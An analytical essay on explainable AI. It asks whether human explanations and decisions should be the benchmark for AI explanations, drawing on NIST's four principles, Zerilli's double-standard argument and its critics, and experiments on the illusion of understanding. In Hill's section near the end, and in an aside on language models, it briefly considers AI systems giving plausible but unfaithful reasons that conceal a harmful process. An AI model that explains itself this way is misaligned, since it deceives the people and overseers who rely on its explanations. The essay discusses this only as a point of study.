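# Human explanation and decision-making as a baseline for judging explainable AI

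## What it means to compare an AI's explanations with a person's

Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to give people reasons for what an AI system does. Banks, hospitals and courts use AI systems in decisions about individuals, and laws in the United States and the European Union require reasons for some of those decisions. Loan officers, doctors and judges who make the same decisions without AI have long had to give reasons too, so they are an obvious baseline for judging AI systems. Researchers use this baseline but disagree about what it measures and how demanding it should be.

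Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan. In one version, a loan officer reads her application, turns it down, and tells her that her income is too irregular to cover the repayments. In the other, a model trained on the bank's past loans scores her below the cut-off, and software attached to the model lists irregular income and a short time at her current address as the reasons.

She might first want to know whether the stated reason contributed to the refusal. Faithfulness is how far an explanation reflects the process that produced the decision. If the officer decided to refuse her out of instant dislike and found the irregular income afterwards, the explanation is unfaithful, even if the officer offers it sincerely. The software's explanation is unfaithful if her income made no difference to the score.

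Plausibility is how convincing or sensible an explanation looks to people, and it does not depend on faithfulness. Irregular income looks like a sensible reason to refuse a loan even when the loan was refused for a different reason. *Four Principles of Explainable AI as Applied to Biometrics* (Phillips and Przybocki, 2020) describes a vision system that correctly labels an object as a car. The explanation offered is that the object is the right size and has four wheels. Nobody reading this would object, but it is false, because the system matched the object to a model of car in its training data.

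Decision accuracy is how often the decision itself is right. An accurate lender, roughly, refuses people who would have defaulted and approves people who would have repaid. A bank can correctly refuse an applicant but misstate why, or wrongly refuse her but report its reasons perfectly. The second is more useful to her because it gives her something to contest.

Both of her explanations came after the decision, which makes them post hoc, as people's explanations usually are. Post hoc explanations of a machine's decision usually come from a separate tool, and *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) describes several. A common one, LIME, takes a single decision, runs the model on altered versions of the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model's weights become the explanation. For the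 loan, LIME would run the scoring model on near-copies of the applicant, some with steadier incomes and some with longer tenancies. LIME has to be able to run the model but doesn't need access to its inner workings. Some models, such as short decision trees, need no such tool because a person can read them directly. The officer's nearest equivalent would be a written lending rule that the officer follows line by line.

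US credit law already requires lenders to explain their decisions faithfully. The CFPB, the federal regulator for consumer finance, states in its commentary on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act rules that a lender's reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender need not tell the applicant how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is enough. The same commentary, reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1002*, applies the rules to all methods of evaluating credit, whether they rely on a person's judgment or a scoring system. Formally, then, the bank's officer and its model face the same standard, but compliance is harder to check for the officer. The bank can rerun its model with one field altered, which it can't do with an officer's decision. An auditor could send matched applications to many officers, but this would reveal something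 about the pattern across the bank, not why this applicant was refused.

### Three uses of the human comparison

"Compared with a person" can mean several things in this literature, and writers do not always keep them apart.

People can serve as rival explainers. The officer and the software are then both judged on whether the reason is faithful and whether the applicant understands it, and the officer's performance becomes the standard that the software should match. Phillips and Przybocki described a similar standard for face recognition. Forensic facial examiners compare images of faces, write reports that state their conclusions, and testify in court about how they reached them. Phillips and Przybocki wrote that an AI system would ideally prepare reports to the same best practices, but they considered this out of reach in 2020.

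Human explanations can also be the standard for scoring an AI's explanations. Suppose the bank asks experienced underwriters to mark the lines of an application that justify a refusal. It can then score the software by how closely its reasons overlap with this human rationale. Phillips and Przybocki discuss a related method, used with a bird classifier built by Hendricks and colleagues. The classifier learned to write explanations from expert birders, and human birders then judged its explanations. Phillips and Przybocki call this measuring "explanation accuracy", but they add that existing work had not explicitly addressed whether an explanation reflects the network's own decision process. That limitation matters more than the name, because birders who know what distinguishes one species from another still don't know what the network responded to. Similarly, a lending model could refuse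 the applicant because of her postcode and still get full marks if attached software printed the reasons underwriters would mark.

The remaining use concerns people's decisions rather than their explanations. Researchers measure how well people do a task without AI, the unaided baseline, and check whether people with AI help match or exceed it. The bank would compare the loans that officers approve alone with the loans they approve after seeing the model's score and reasons. Phillips and colleagues cite such an experiment by Lai and Tan, which measured how accurately people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, either from the review alone or with a machine's explanations beside it. Because the measure is accuracy, an unfaithful explanation would pass if it happened to steer people towards the right answer.

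Evidence that matters for one of these uses may be irrelevant to another, or may even count the opposite way. Suppose loan officers often misreport their reasons. Software that only has to explain as well as they do then has an easier standard to meet. Their explanations also become a less reliable answer key, if the key is supposed to record how good decisions get made, but the misreporting has no bearing on how many bad loans they approve.

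### NIST's four principles and its verdict on people

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement and standards, made this comparison in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. NIST released a draft in August 2020 and the final report, by Phillips and colleagues, in September 2021. The report sets out what an explainable AI system should do, and its eighth section is about whether people do the same. The comparison covers only people's explanations of their own judgments, such as why they approved a loan, and not explanations of other things, such as why the sky is blue.

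Phillips and colleagues' first principle, "explanation", requires a system to supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or its process. A system can satisfy it even if the reasons are wrong or unintelligible. People meet this requirement easily enough, since they can produce many types of explanation. But Phillips and colleagues warn that putting a judgment into words can interfere with it, and that experts may find their judgments especially hard to verbalise because so much of their skill has become automatic.

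A "meaningful" explanation is one that its intended audience understands. For human explanations, the paper considers whether listeners reach the conclusion the explainer intended and whether they agree with one another about what it is. Its test case is forensic scientists explaining evidence to juries. Citing a review of research on how jurors understand such evidence, the paper reports that most types of explanation from forensic scientists are misleading or prone to confusion, and so do not meet this standard.

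NIST calls faithfulness "explanation accuracy." Phillips and colleagues judge people most harshly on this principle. Based on psychological studies of introspection, they conclude that people do not reliably meet it and are largely unaware that they don't.

Under the last principle, "knowledge limits", a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it is confident enough in its output. A bird classifier that receives a picture of an apple should report that it found no bird. People meet this principle only partly. They estimate their own ability poorly, particularly relative to other people's, but their confidence in a given decision tracks its accuracy better than chance, and they often know when they have made an error without being told.

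Overall, the authors find that people show "only limited ability" to meet the principles, and they call this a benchmark against which to compare AI systems. They also claim that people as a comparison group "can inform the development of benchmark metrics", but they are rather vague about how. A benchmark metric needs a task, a scoring rule and a human score. The section on people reviews the literature and gives a verdict under each heading, but it provides none of the three.

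Phillips and colleagues also leave open what standard machines should meet. They note that some people would hold machines to a much higher standard than humans, while others would be content with machines that are as good. They ask how much better machines would need to be, in what respects, and how anyone would measure "as good as". They maintain that human performance is a helpful baseline whichever side one takes. This is a defensible position for a measurement agency, because knowing how well people explain themselves does not settle what to demand of a lender's software. Someone could read a poor result for people as grounds for leniency towards machines or as a warning against copying people. When NIST announced the draft, it wrote of an "apparent double standard", but whether there is one, and whether it would be wrong, is a separate dispute.

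### The objection from the Institute for Defense Analyses

*Comments Received on Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* lists more than fifty responses to NIST's call for public comment on the draft. Among the comments considered here, the most direct criticism of the human baseline came from Haga and Vickers (2020) of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They advised NIST to cut the section.

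They objected that the draft gave no argument for why people would make a useful benchmark and no operational metric for quantifying the comparison. They also said that its review covered only human weaknesses and mixed research on different populations, including novices and experts. Many AI systems, they added, are not meant to imitate human decision-making, so human explanations may have no special relevance to them. If NIST insisted on keeping the section, they said, it should compare AI with people trained in explaining complex topics, such as teachers, journalists and science communication researchers, and include those people's strengths.

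The point about metrics seems right, and it is the most damaging. To compare the bank's officers with its software, one might take the reasons each gives for a set of refusals, change the corresponding facts in the applications, and count how often the decision changes. Without some such procedure, the claim that people are unreliable doesn't establish whether a given system is more or less reliable than they are.

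The complaint about mixed populations is also fair, but it is unclear which way correcting for it would shift the comparison. A loan officer with twenty years' experience might explain a refusal better than a laboratory volunteer would. But if expertise makes a skill automatic and harder to put into words, as Phillips and colleagues suggest, the officer could judge applicants better than the volunteer and still describe less accurately how they reached the decision.

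Teachers and journalists, the proposed replacement group, would give a sensible target for clarity but tell us little about faithfulness. They are good at making a subject clear to an audience, which is what NIST's "meaningful" principle is about. But they mostly explain the world, such as photosynthesis or a budget, while NIST had asked about people explaining their own decisions. Skill at explaining inflation is no evidence that a journalist can say accurately why she chose one story over another. Teachers and journalists are a closer match for tools like LIME, which are separate from the system whose decisions they explain, much as a reporter is separate from the central bank. For a system that explains itself, a better human counterpart might be the forensic examiner, who has training and also has to account for a personal judgment under questioning.

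Other commenters wanted the section kept. Hall (2020), in *Comments on NIST XAI Draft Whitepaper*, a letter that Andrew Burt of the firm bnh.ai also signed, found the discussion of people "valuable and fascinating", because explanations of AI depend on human comprehension and developers often neglect that. But Hall too thought it "somewhat detached" from the goals of explainable AI. Hall asked more urgently for ways to measure explanation accuracy, reporting that lenders feared spending years and millions of dollars on an explanation technique only to find that regulators would not accept it or that it was inaccurate. Hall suggested several methods that don't require a human explanation for comparison, including building artificial data in which the true drivers of the outcome are known, checking explanations against those from an older and more transparent model, and testing whether explanations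 stay stable when the data or the model changes slightly.

### What NIST changed

NIST held a workshop with 563 attendees in January 2021, between the draft and final versions of its report. According to NIST (2021), the three panels covered explanations across an AI system's life cycle, the role of explainability in trustworthy AI, and risk management, but not the human baseline.

The final version keeps the section on people under the same title but moves it from sixth place to eighth. It also keeps, with small differences of wording, the statement that people's explanations of their own choices are "largely unreliable", which NIST had quoted when it announced the draft. NIST added the opening passage on whether machines should equal or surpass people. This only partly meets the demand for a justification, because NIST asserts that a human baseline is helpful whatever one's view on that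 question, without arguing the point. NIST did not adopt teachers or journalists as a comparison group, and it still drew on studies of lay people and experts without separating them. The criticism that the review dwells on weaknesses is a little too strong for the final version, given what it reports about people's confidence and their awareness of their own errors, but the review is still heavily negative overall.

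Other revisions went further. Haga and Vickers complained that the draft's definition of an output as the result of a query made little sense for a self-driving car. The final definition includes actions and gives a car's navigation as an example. The draft asked for explanations "understandable to individual users", and the final report replaces "individual users" with "intended consumer(s)". Golbin (2020), commenting for the accounting firm PwC, objected that the draft required an explanation in every instance, whether or not anyone needed one. In the final report, Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that some AI systems may not require explanations.

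The largest addition was a new section on evaluating explanations, which partly does what Hall had asked for. It separates tests of whether people understand an explanation from those of whether the explanation is faithful. One of the faithfulness tests comes from a paper by Alvarez Melis and Jaakkola that Hall had recommended in the letter. Researchers remove features from the input and measure how far the model's confidence in its answer drops. If removing the features that an explanation lists as important has no effect, the explanation is suspect. The authors found too little work on knowledge limits to review.

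These tests are for machines, and the report's section on people does not apply them. NIST's *AI Research* (2020) page, now marked as no longer updated, still describes a "metrologist's guide" to AI systems as something the agency intends to develop. A bank that used the 2021 report to compare its loan officer with its scoring model would find several ways to test the model's explanations but no procedure for testing the officer's.

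## The case for one standard for people and machines

A widely cited argument against asking more of machines comes from Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They hold that a double standard exists and that, for explanations at least, nobody has justified it. They support a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but dispute what kind of explanation people should ask for. In steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

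1. People who make important decisions are opaque. Neither they nor anyone else can fully describe the process that led to a given decision.
2. We accept the reasons these people give anyway, and such reasons are generally good enough for judging whether a decision was justified.
3. AI systems can supply explanations of the same kind, even when their inner workings are opaque.
4. How much explanation a decision needs depends on what is at stake, and not on who or what made it, unless there is a strong reason to treat the two differently.
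5. So anyone who demands an account of an AI system's inner workings, while accepting ordinary reasons from people, applies an unjustified double standard.

Zerilli and colleagues argue that human decisions are opaque, drawing on psychological evidence that people misreport their own motives and on how institutions work. A judge may settle on a fair outcome and then search for precedents to support it. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible, because only the trial judge saw the witness testify. A sentencing judge can list how much weight each factor received, but how the judge arrived at those weights stays hidden.

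Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* reduces the argument to two premises before attacking it. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as a human decision-maker. The second is that, if so, the concern that AI should be more transparent is mistaken. This version omits the claim that human reasons are good enough, which the argument needs because a person and an AI can be equally opaque and both too opaque to trust with a bail decision.

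The evidence of human opacity also makes that claim harder to defend. If a loan officer's stated reason often hides the real one, it is not obvious why such reasons should satisfy anyone. Zerilli and colleagues answer that usefulness and truth are different, and that thoughtful human reasons are very useful even though they don't reveal the process behind a decision. This answer is convincing for a reason that is merely incomplete, but much less so for a false one. An applicant who is refused because of her postcode, but told that her income is too unsteady, could spend a year steadying it without improving her chances.

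### Dennett's three levels

Zerilli and colleagues take their account of reasons from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three levels of explanation for what something does. A physical explanation uses physics and chemistry. A design explanation covers how a thing's parts work together, as anatomy does for a body. An intentional, or reason-giving, explanation treats the thing as an agent and cites its beliefs, aims and reasons.

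Their example is Mary, who stays home on a Saturday night. A friend who wonders why would learn that she had an expensive week and is trying to save for a home. This explains her decision without mentioning her brain. A design explanation would have to describe the mechanisms by which her brain reached the decision, and a physical one would describe the electrochemistry of billions of neurons. Either might be accurate in every detail and still not help the friend.

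The same three levels apply to the bank's scoring model. Someone could describe the currents in its chips, describe the network's structure and the numbers it learned in training, or say that the model refused the applicant because it took irregular income as a sign of default.

Zerilli and colleagues place justification at the level of reasons because they see justifying an action as part of practical reasoning, which people use to work out what to do. Explanations of this kind are selective, since people want only the significant factors. They are also usually contrastive. For example, a loan applicant wants to know why the bank refused her instead of approving her. And they are a form of conversation, in which a speaker should say only what is necessary and relevant. A printout of a network's parameters breaks those rules, so Zerilli and colleagues think that it can make a decision less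 transparent to the person affected.

Zerilli and colleagues extend this from Mary to officials. Some reasons are acceptable in private life but not in public office. For example, a person can refuse to move to Auckland because they dislike it, but a public body can't reason that way. Zerilli and colleagues count this as a difference in the content of the reasoning. A judge passing sentence must consider more beliefs than Mary and follow stricter rules about which ones count, but still reasons from beliefs and aims to a decision. They know of no case in which anyone required a human decision-maker to supply a design explanation.

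This is a good account of what the refused applicant wants. It specifies what kind of thing her explanation should mention, but an explanation of that kind can still be false. Mary could tell her friend that she stayed in to save for a house when she really stayed in to avoid someone.

Zerilli and colleagues point to four styles of explanation for AI systems that Binns and colleagues collected, with car insurance as the example. The first shows how strongly each factor, such as age or night driving, raised or lowered the predicted risk. The second states what would have changed the result, such as that the driver would have qualified for the cheapest tier if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night. The third describes a similar past customer, and the fourth gives the share of drivers in various groups who qualified. Zerilli and colleagues think the first two are especially close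 to the explanations human decision-makers give, and they compare the list of factors to a judge's sentencing remarks. The similarity is only partial, since a judge would normally also say why a factor matters.

The behavioural scientist Nick Chater, writing for Warwick Business School, similarly argues that explanation "need not require the unveiling of hidden circuitry" and that people achieve it by interacting until they understand one another. A printed list of factors cannot meet that standard, because the applicant cannot ask a follow-up question.

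### The House of Lords demand and its cost

Zerilli and colleagues' main example of the double standard is *AI in the UK*, an April 2018 report by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The committee wrote that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on a person's life unless the system could generate a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. It accepted that this might mean delaying some uses of deep neural networks until alternatives existed. It also wanted regulators in certain safety-critical fields to have the authority to require more transparent kinds of AI, "even at the potential expense of power and accuracy".

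Zerilli and colleagues object that the committee's rule could keep better systems out of use. Suppose a hospital can choose between a simple diagnostic system that its staff can read line by line and a deep network that misses fewer tumours. Under the rule, it might have to take the system that misses more tumours, or keep relying on radiologists, whose own reading of a scan nobody can inspect either. The rule would have the greatest effect in medicine, law and finance, where Zerilli and colleagues think the new methods have most to offer.

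The committee evidently meant more by "full and satisfactory" than a good list of reasons, though that weaker reading would make it easier to defend. It wrote that thorough explanations were not yet possible for deep networks, even though LIME had been producing lists of influential factors for them since 2016.

How much is lost will vary a great deal from case to case. Zerilli himself later cited a study by Dressel and Farid of a tool that US authorities use to predict reoffending. The tool drew on 137 variables, but two of them, age and number of previous convictions, were enough to predict its output. Replacing a tool like that with a rule anyone can read would presumably sacrifice little.

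Zerilli and colleagues think stricter rules for AI than for people would probably be justified if AI became far more accurate and less discriminatory than people. They are less persuaded that AI needs stricter rules because one algorithm can make decisions about millions of people. A supreme court's decisions also bind a whole country, and the higher stakes should raise the standard in both cases. They also don't accept that machines need closer scrutiny because nobody can punish them, since penalties exist to correct human motives that machines lack.

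They also doubt that committees make human decisions much more transparent, and cite an experiment by Langer and colleagues. People were more willing to let someone cut into a photocopier queue if the person gave a reason, even one as empty as having to make copies. This supports their doubt about committees, but it also poses a problem for their own claim that human reasons are good enough. If people accept empty reasons, their satisfaction with a reason is weak evidence that it is adequate.

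### Zerilli's predictive test

The 2019 argument doesn't include a standard for how accurate a machine's reasons have to be. Zerilli (2020), in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, added one based on prediction. If the bank refused the applicant because of her irregular income, someone who knows this should be able to predict how the model would treat her if she had a steady income. This is a test of simulatability, which is how much an explanation helps someone predict what the decider will do in other cases.

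Zerilli gives the example of an invented parole tool that classes prisoners as high risk if their offence scores above 8 out of 10 for seriousness and they are over 21. Someone who knows this can predict that the tool will class a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence rated 7 as low risk. If the tool's output matches, that is some evidence for the explanation. The explanation also has to be brief enough for the person to grasp, because someone could copy a system's behaviour, and so predict it, without understanding it.

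Zerilli asks that an explanation predict significantly better than chance, and no worse than the explanations people give of their own decisions to those affected. The human baseline sets a minimum accuracy, but he concedes that it may be impossible to measure how faithfully the reasons people give reflect their motives. Like NIST's benchmark, his test therefore sets a human standard without a measure of how well people perform.

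Instead of a score, he gives two reasons to expect machines to do at least as well: the systems he has in mind are too simple to have deceptive motives, and they are unlikely to be more complex than brains. The first reason was reasonable for the supervised systems he was discussing, which learn from labelled examples to predict outcomes such as default or reoffending. It doesn't apply to language models that write their own explanations, because they can write misleading ones. The comparison with brains is even weaker. A short reason from a loan officer may let another person predict a good deal about the officer's decisions, because the two share so much background about money and risk. A simpler system that has picked up an unfamiliar pattern could be harder to predict from a short reason.

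An explanation can also pass the test without being faithful to the model. Zerilli describes a reoffending model that uses age and criminal history, both correlated with race, but not race itself. An explanation that gave race as the reason for a high score would misdescribe what the model used. He calls such an explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable, provided that it predicted the scores. It would alert people to a pattern they should know about. But a lender that explained a credit decision this way would break US credit rules, which require it to describe the factors it actually considered.

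A better example for him is an image classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined using LIME. It was supposed to tell wolves from huskies, but it relied on snow in the background because the wolf photographs in its training data usually contained snow. That explanation is short and predicts the classifier's behaviour, and anyone who hears it can see that the classifier's reason is bad and reject the decision without knowing how the network works internally.

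Zerilli argues that such explanations are often but not always sufficient. Engineers need design explanations to repair faults. Doctors may also need more than the model's reason when that reason is baffling. For example, Caruana and colleagues reported a system that associated asthma with recovery from pneumonia. The likely cause was that hospitals treat pneumonia more aggressively in patients with asthma, which no one could have learned from the reason "has asthma" alone.

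He also gives a more guarded version of the argument for parity. When an institution replaces a human with a machine, it should presume that the norms that governed the human still apply, and depart from them only if something about the machine outweighs that presumption. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue that this happens in two kinds of situation.

### Buckner on flattering comparisons

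Buckner (2021), in *Comparative Bias in the Science of Machine Behaviour*, draws a similar conclusion from research on animals. Comparative psychologists have sometimes tested children on a familiar caregiver's lap and chimpanzees with strangers behind a plastic screen, then attributed the difference in scores to the children's minds. Buckner calls the underlying mistake "anthropofabulation", which means defining an ability by its human version while overestimating how well humans perform.

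Buckner thinks this mistake leads people discussing opacity to confuse the question of what caused a decision with the question of whether it was correct and why anyone should trust it. He argues that people's own justifications often fail to cite the causes of what they did. Yet common sense holds that people can answer both questions at once by introspection, so a machine that needs a separate method for each seems deficient.

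His machine examples show that an explanation's plausibility can differ from its faithfulness. Some tools search for the image that most excites a given unit in a network, and the results are strange hybrids, such as a "pig-snail". Researchers who applied the method to neurons in a live monkey got similar hybrids, so the strangeness is not unique to machines. Ehsan and colleagues built a system that explained a game-playing program's moves with justifications borrowed from human players. People found these more satisfying than more causally accurate alternatives, including a robot that reported its calculated confidence in each action. This preference for plausibility over faithfulness should worry anyone who would judge explanations by whether their audience likes them.

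Buckner concludes that, in a fair comparison, neural networks have no basic interpretability problem that human minds don't share. He doesn't propose a rule for regulators on this basis, and he grants that there may be good reasons to demand more of machines than of people. *Anthropocentric bias* (2024) makes a related complaint about research on large language models, suggesting that researchers who judge the models by unequal standards are often trying to avoid the opposite error of crediting them with human abilities on thin evidence.

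### Do people overrate how well they understand human deciders?

Zerilli and colleagues suspect that the double standard arises because people overestimate human transparency. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) tested a similar claim in *The Human Black-Box*. They recruited about 400 people online for each of three experiments. Participants considered how either a person or an algorithm judges a prisoner's risk of reoffending, assesses job applicants from video interviews, or diagnoses osteoarthritis from scans.

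Half of the participants rated their understanding of the process straight away, from 1 (none) to 7 (complete). The others first had to explain the process in detail, writing "GAP" wherever they did not know something or couldn't explain it, before giving a rating. Trying to explain something tends to show people how little they know about it, so lower ratings in the second group suggest that the first group overestimated its understanding. The average ratings were as follows.

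| Decision | Decider | Rated straight away | Rated after explaining | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending | Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 | 2.13 |
| Risk of reoffending | Algorithm | 3.96 | 3.03 | 0.93 |
| Job interviews | Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 | 2.18 |
| Job interviews | Algorithm | 4.15 | 2.94 | 1.21 |
| Scans | Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 | 1.75 |
| Scans | Algorithm | 3.17 | 2.61 | 0.56 |

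Explaining lowered the ratings for every decider, but by about a point more for people than for algorithms. This extra drop accounted for a small share of the variation between participants (a partial eta squared of 0.02 or 0.03). The recruiter was still rated 0.8 points higher than the algorithm after the explanation task, so people's advantage did not always disappear.

Bonezzi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to projection, in which people assume a judge reasons as they would. In a further experiment with 400 people, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge a prisoner's risk and do it well, and told others the reverse. Among those who heard it was easy, participants' confidence that they understood the judge fell by 1.38 points after the explanation task, compared with 0.72 for the algorithm, a difference of 0.38 standard deviations. Among those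 who heard it was hard, confidence about the judge fell by only 0.48 points, and the judge and the algorithm no longer differed reliably. Similarly, in an experiment on diagnosis from scans, participants who first had to describe how they differed from a radiologist showed a smaller illusion about the radiologist, by about half a standard deviation.

In five preregistered experiments with 2,699 participants, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found that people overestimated their understanding of human medical decisions. Participants thought they understood these decisions better than an algorithm's, and were more reluctant to use the algorithm as a result. Brief interventions that made people feel they understood the algorithm increased their willingness to use it. In early results presented in 2020, the intervention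 cut the gap in felt understanding between human and algorithm from 1.10 points to 0.08 on a seven-point scale, and the gap in willingness to use them from 0.57 points to 0.01. Such interventions also worked in a field study using Google ads for a skin cancer detection app, with a sample of 14,013.

Together these experiments make a decent case that the public overrates how well it understands human decisions, but they don't establish that human deciders and algorithms are equally opaque. Bonezzi and colleagues asked participants to rate their understanding, and did not compare participants' accounts with how any real judge decides. Because projection sometimes works, someone who can't explain a judge's reasoning may still predict the judge's decisions fairly well. On Zerilli's predictive test, that would count in favour of human explanations. Participants also had no information about how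 the decider worked, whereas a refused applicant usually gets at least a stated reason. Cadario and colleagues' interventions raised a feeling of understanding, which a plausible but unfaithful explanation could presumably raise just as well.

Bonezzi and colleagues report three more experiments in which members of the public demanded less transparency from human deciders than from algorithms, so the attitude that Zerilli and colleagues describe does exist. But neither group of researchers studied legislators, and the House of Lords may have had other grounds for its demand.

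The demand could be right even if the illusion did lie behind it. Suppose a regulator makes banks test their scoring models because it wrongly believes that loan officers always know why they refuse people. The tests might still be cheap and catch a model that refuses applicants because of their postcodes, and those would be good reasons for the rule whatever the regulator believed. To show that the rule is wrong, a critic would have to show that its drawbacks outweigh its benefits, as Zerilli and colleagues try to do by pointing to the loss of accurate systems.

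Someone who learns that loan officers are harder to understand than they seemed could ask less of the model or more of the officers. Zerilli and colleagues' rule permits either, since it ties the standard to the stakes and applies the same standard to people and machines. For high-stakes decisions, they favour strict auditing of both, with periodic independent reviews of how well each performs. A bank that followed this advice would have to start auditing its loan officers as closely as its model.

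## The case for asking more of machines

Critics of a single standard for people and machines mostly accept that people often cannot say what drove their decisions, but they still want machines to explain more. Some point out that people design machines and can inspect them. Others think an opaque machine may be more dangerous than an opaque person, or that human reasons come with commitments and institutions that machines lack.

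### What the 737 MAX explanation leaves out

Günther and Kasirzadeh begin with the principle, shared by Zerilli and colleagues, that consequential decisions should be as transparent as reasonable effort and expense allow. Zerilli and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody, to their knowledge, had argued that algorithms could be more transparent than people. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that they can be when it comes to design explanations, because an engineer can usually look up an algorithm's structure, whereas neuroscientists still can't trace how the brain's wiring produces a belief or an intention. If a machine can reveal more than a person with little effort or expense, the shared principle already requires it to.

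Their main example is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8 that crashed in October 2018 (they misdate it to 2017), killing 189 people. Software that adjusted the aircraft's angle relied heavily on one sensor. When that sensor malfunctioned and sent a false reading, the software pushed the nose down. A reason-giving explanation would be that the system believed the nose was too high and decided to lower it. This explanation makes the system sound almost sensible, but it hides the fault that let one broken sensor bring the plane down. A system that compared several sensors would have had the same "belief" if all of them were wrong, but it would have needed a different repair.

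A fuller reason, such as that the system trusted one sensor too much, is itself a design explanation because it describes the system's parts, so it doesn't show that reasons are enough. A better reply is that Zerilli's *Explaining machine learning decisions* already allows for the case, since it grants that engineers need design explanations to repair faults, and crash investigators are in the same position. The refused loan applicant is in a different position, and a diagram of the scoring model wouldn't tell her whether to reapply.

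Günther and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that human behaviour sometimes calls for a design explanation too. They describe a patient whose neurological disorder makes him swear at people involuntarily. The disorder, rather than a desire to insult people, explains his swearing. They think the double standard still holds because design explanations are usually feasible for algorithms and often aren't for people. People can also change an algorithm far more easily than a brain, so they bear more responsibility for what the algorithm does.

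Responsibility seems the stronger reason to ask more of machines. It places the duty on the manufacturer or the bank, which chose one design and could have chosen another. But they have less control over a system that learns. Engineers wrote the rules that the 737's software followed, while nobody at the bank wrote the scoring model's weights. The bank did choose the past loans that the model learned from, and a design explanation might show that hardly any went to self-employed borrowers. That would be worth knowing, but it wouldn't establish why the model refused this applicant.

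Günther and Kasirzadeh treat the higher standard only as a default, which could be relaxed if it kept powerful but opaque systems out of fields where they might bring a breakthrough. Their position is therefore fairly close to that of Zerilli and colleagues, and the two groups disagree mainly about who has to make the case. Günther and Kasirzadeh also mention, but don't develop, the point that people have a right to privacy, which limits how intrusively anyone may inspect them. Machines have no such right, so this difference would justify unequal standards even if brains became easy to read.

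### Features that nobody can name

The single standard also depends on AI systems being able to supply reasons of the human kind. Günther and Kasirzadeh doubt that all of them can. They imagine a neural network that decides whether a picture contains a dog, using 1,200 inputs that each give the colour of a pixel. The network combines these inputs into new features, and a decisive one might be:

x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

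Here x₁ is the value of the first pixel, x₂ that of the second, and so on. Nothing in this corresponds to a belief such as "dogs have four legs". Someone could still say what would have changed the answer, for example that the network would have reported a dog if the second pixel had been blue. But the second pixel may make no difference in the next picture, so attributing to the network a belief that its colour matters doesn't predict what the network will do. Dennett requires a reason-giving explanation to predict behaviour reliably, and this one doesn't. Günther and Kasirzadeh call such a system a "proper" black box.

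A tool such as LIME might translate the feature into familiar terms. Günther and Kasirzadeh reply that the translation is only an approximation, and that nobody can verify its faithfulness without understanding the original feature. The second claim is too strong, because researchers can test an explanation without reading any internal feature. To test whether a classifier relies on snow, for example, they can paste the same animals onto grass and see whether its answers change. An approximate reason that keeps passing such tests meets Zerilli's predictive standard. If no reason passes, Günther and Kasirzadeh are right about that network. Their formula is invented, so it illustrates what a proper black box would be like but not how common such black boxes are.

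They conclude that only design explanations are left for these systems. Such an explanation does little to help the person affected, because it is the formula. If a bank's model worked this way, their argument would be a better reason not to use it for loan decisions than to publish its equations.

### Hill on what opacity can hide

Hill is willing to grant that AI is as transparent as people, but he thinks machines need more transparency because of what their opaque parts might do. The hidden processes behind human decisions evolved slowly, in similar environments, and are much the same in everyone. Opaque AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data, and have whatever goals their makers give them.

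His extreme example comes from writers such as Nick Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser, who regard AI as a threat to humanity's existence. No person, however murky their motives, would choose to turn the universe into paper clips, but an AI system might do so as a strange way of fulfilling its instructions. If it could also offer plausible, human-sounding reasons for each step, it would be more dangerous, because those reasons would reassure people about a process that didn't take their welfare into account.

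Hill's more ordinary example is discrimination. Human racism also has opaque causes, but it takes predictable forms. He worries that AI will "take our racism and run with it", creating new forms of unfairness and new ways to hide them. A regulator who suspects loan officers of prejudice knows to compare refusals by race, sex and neighbourhood. A model might penalise people who apply at night from an old phone, a group with no name or advocates, while the software meant to explain its decisions lists "short credit history" as the reason.

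Hill's premise that human opacity is safe needs a lot of qualification. He picked a disaster that people would not cause, but people have caused many others, including wars and genocides, often while giving reasons that their followers found convincing. He concedes that opaque human processes lead to racist decisions, and claims only that the racism is predictable. Predictability doesn't remove the harm, and uniformity can make it worse, since an applicant whom every loan officer in town distrusts for the same reason can't escape by trying another bank. "Safe" therefore has to mean something like "unlikely to destroy humanity", which nobody had the means to do for most of history.

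The claims about stability and uniformity also depend on which people and systems are compared. Loan officers disagree with one another, and the same officer may be harsher late on a Friday. A scoring model that the bank has stopped updating gives the same application the same score every time. If many banks buy the same model, its hidden flaws will vary less from bank to bank than their loan officers' flaws do. Hill's contrast is fair for AI as a whole, and especially for general-purpose systems that developers replace every few months, but it is much weaker for a narrow model with a long record.

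Hill accepts the principle behind this objection. He thinks there might be no relevant difference between people and opaque AI if there were only one kind of opaque AI, it changed as slowly as people do, and it had proved as predictable over a long period. He also would not entrust decisions to new kinds of humans who were as varied and fast-changing as AI. He therefore denies defending a double standard, since he applies the same test to both and expects machines to do worse. Zerilli and colleagues could accept much of this, because they already hold that the standard should depend on the stakes.

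Hill's remedy is harder to defend. If a system can produce convincing reasons that conceal what it is doing, asking it for more reasons won't help. People would need evidence about its process, or about how it behaves under many tests. Hill's argument supports closer scrutiny of AI, but it supports more explanation only if that means design explanation.

### Peters on reasons as commitments

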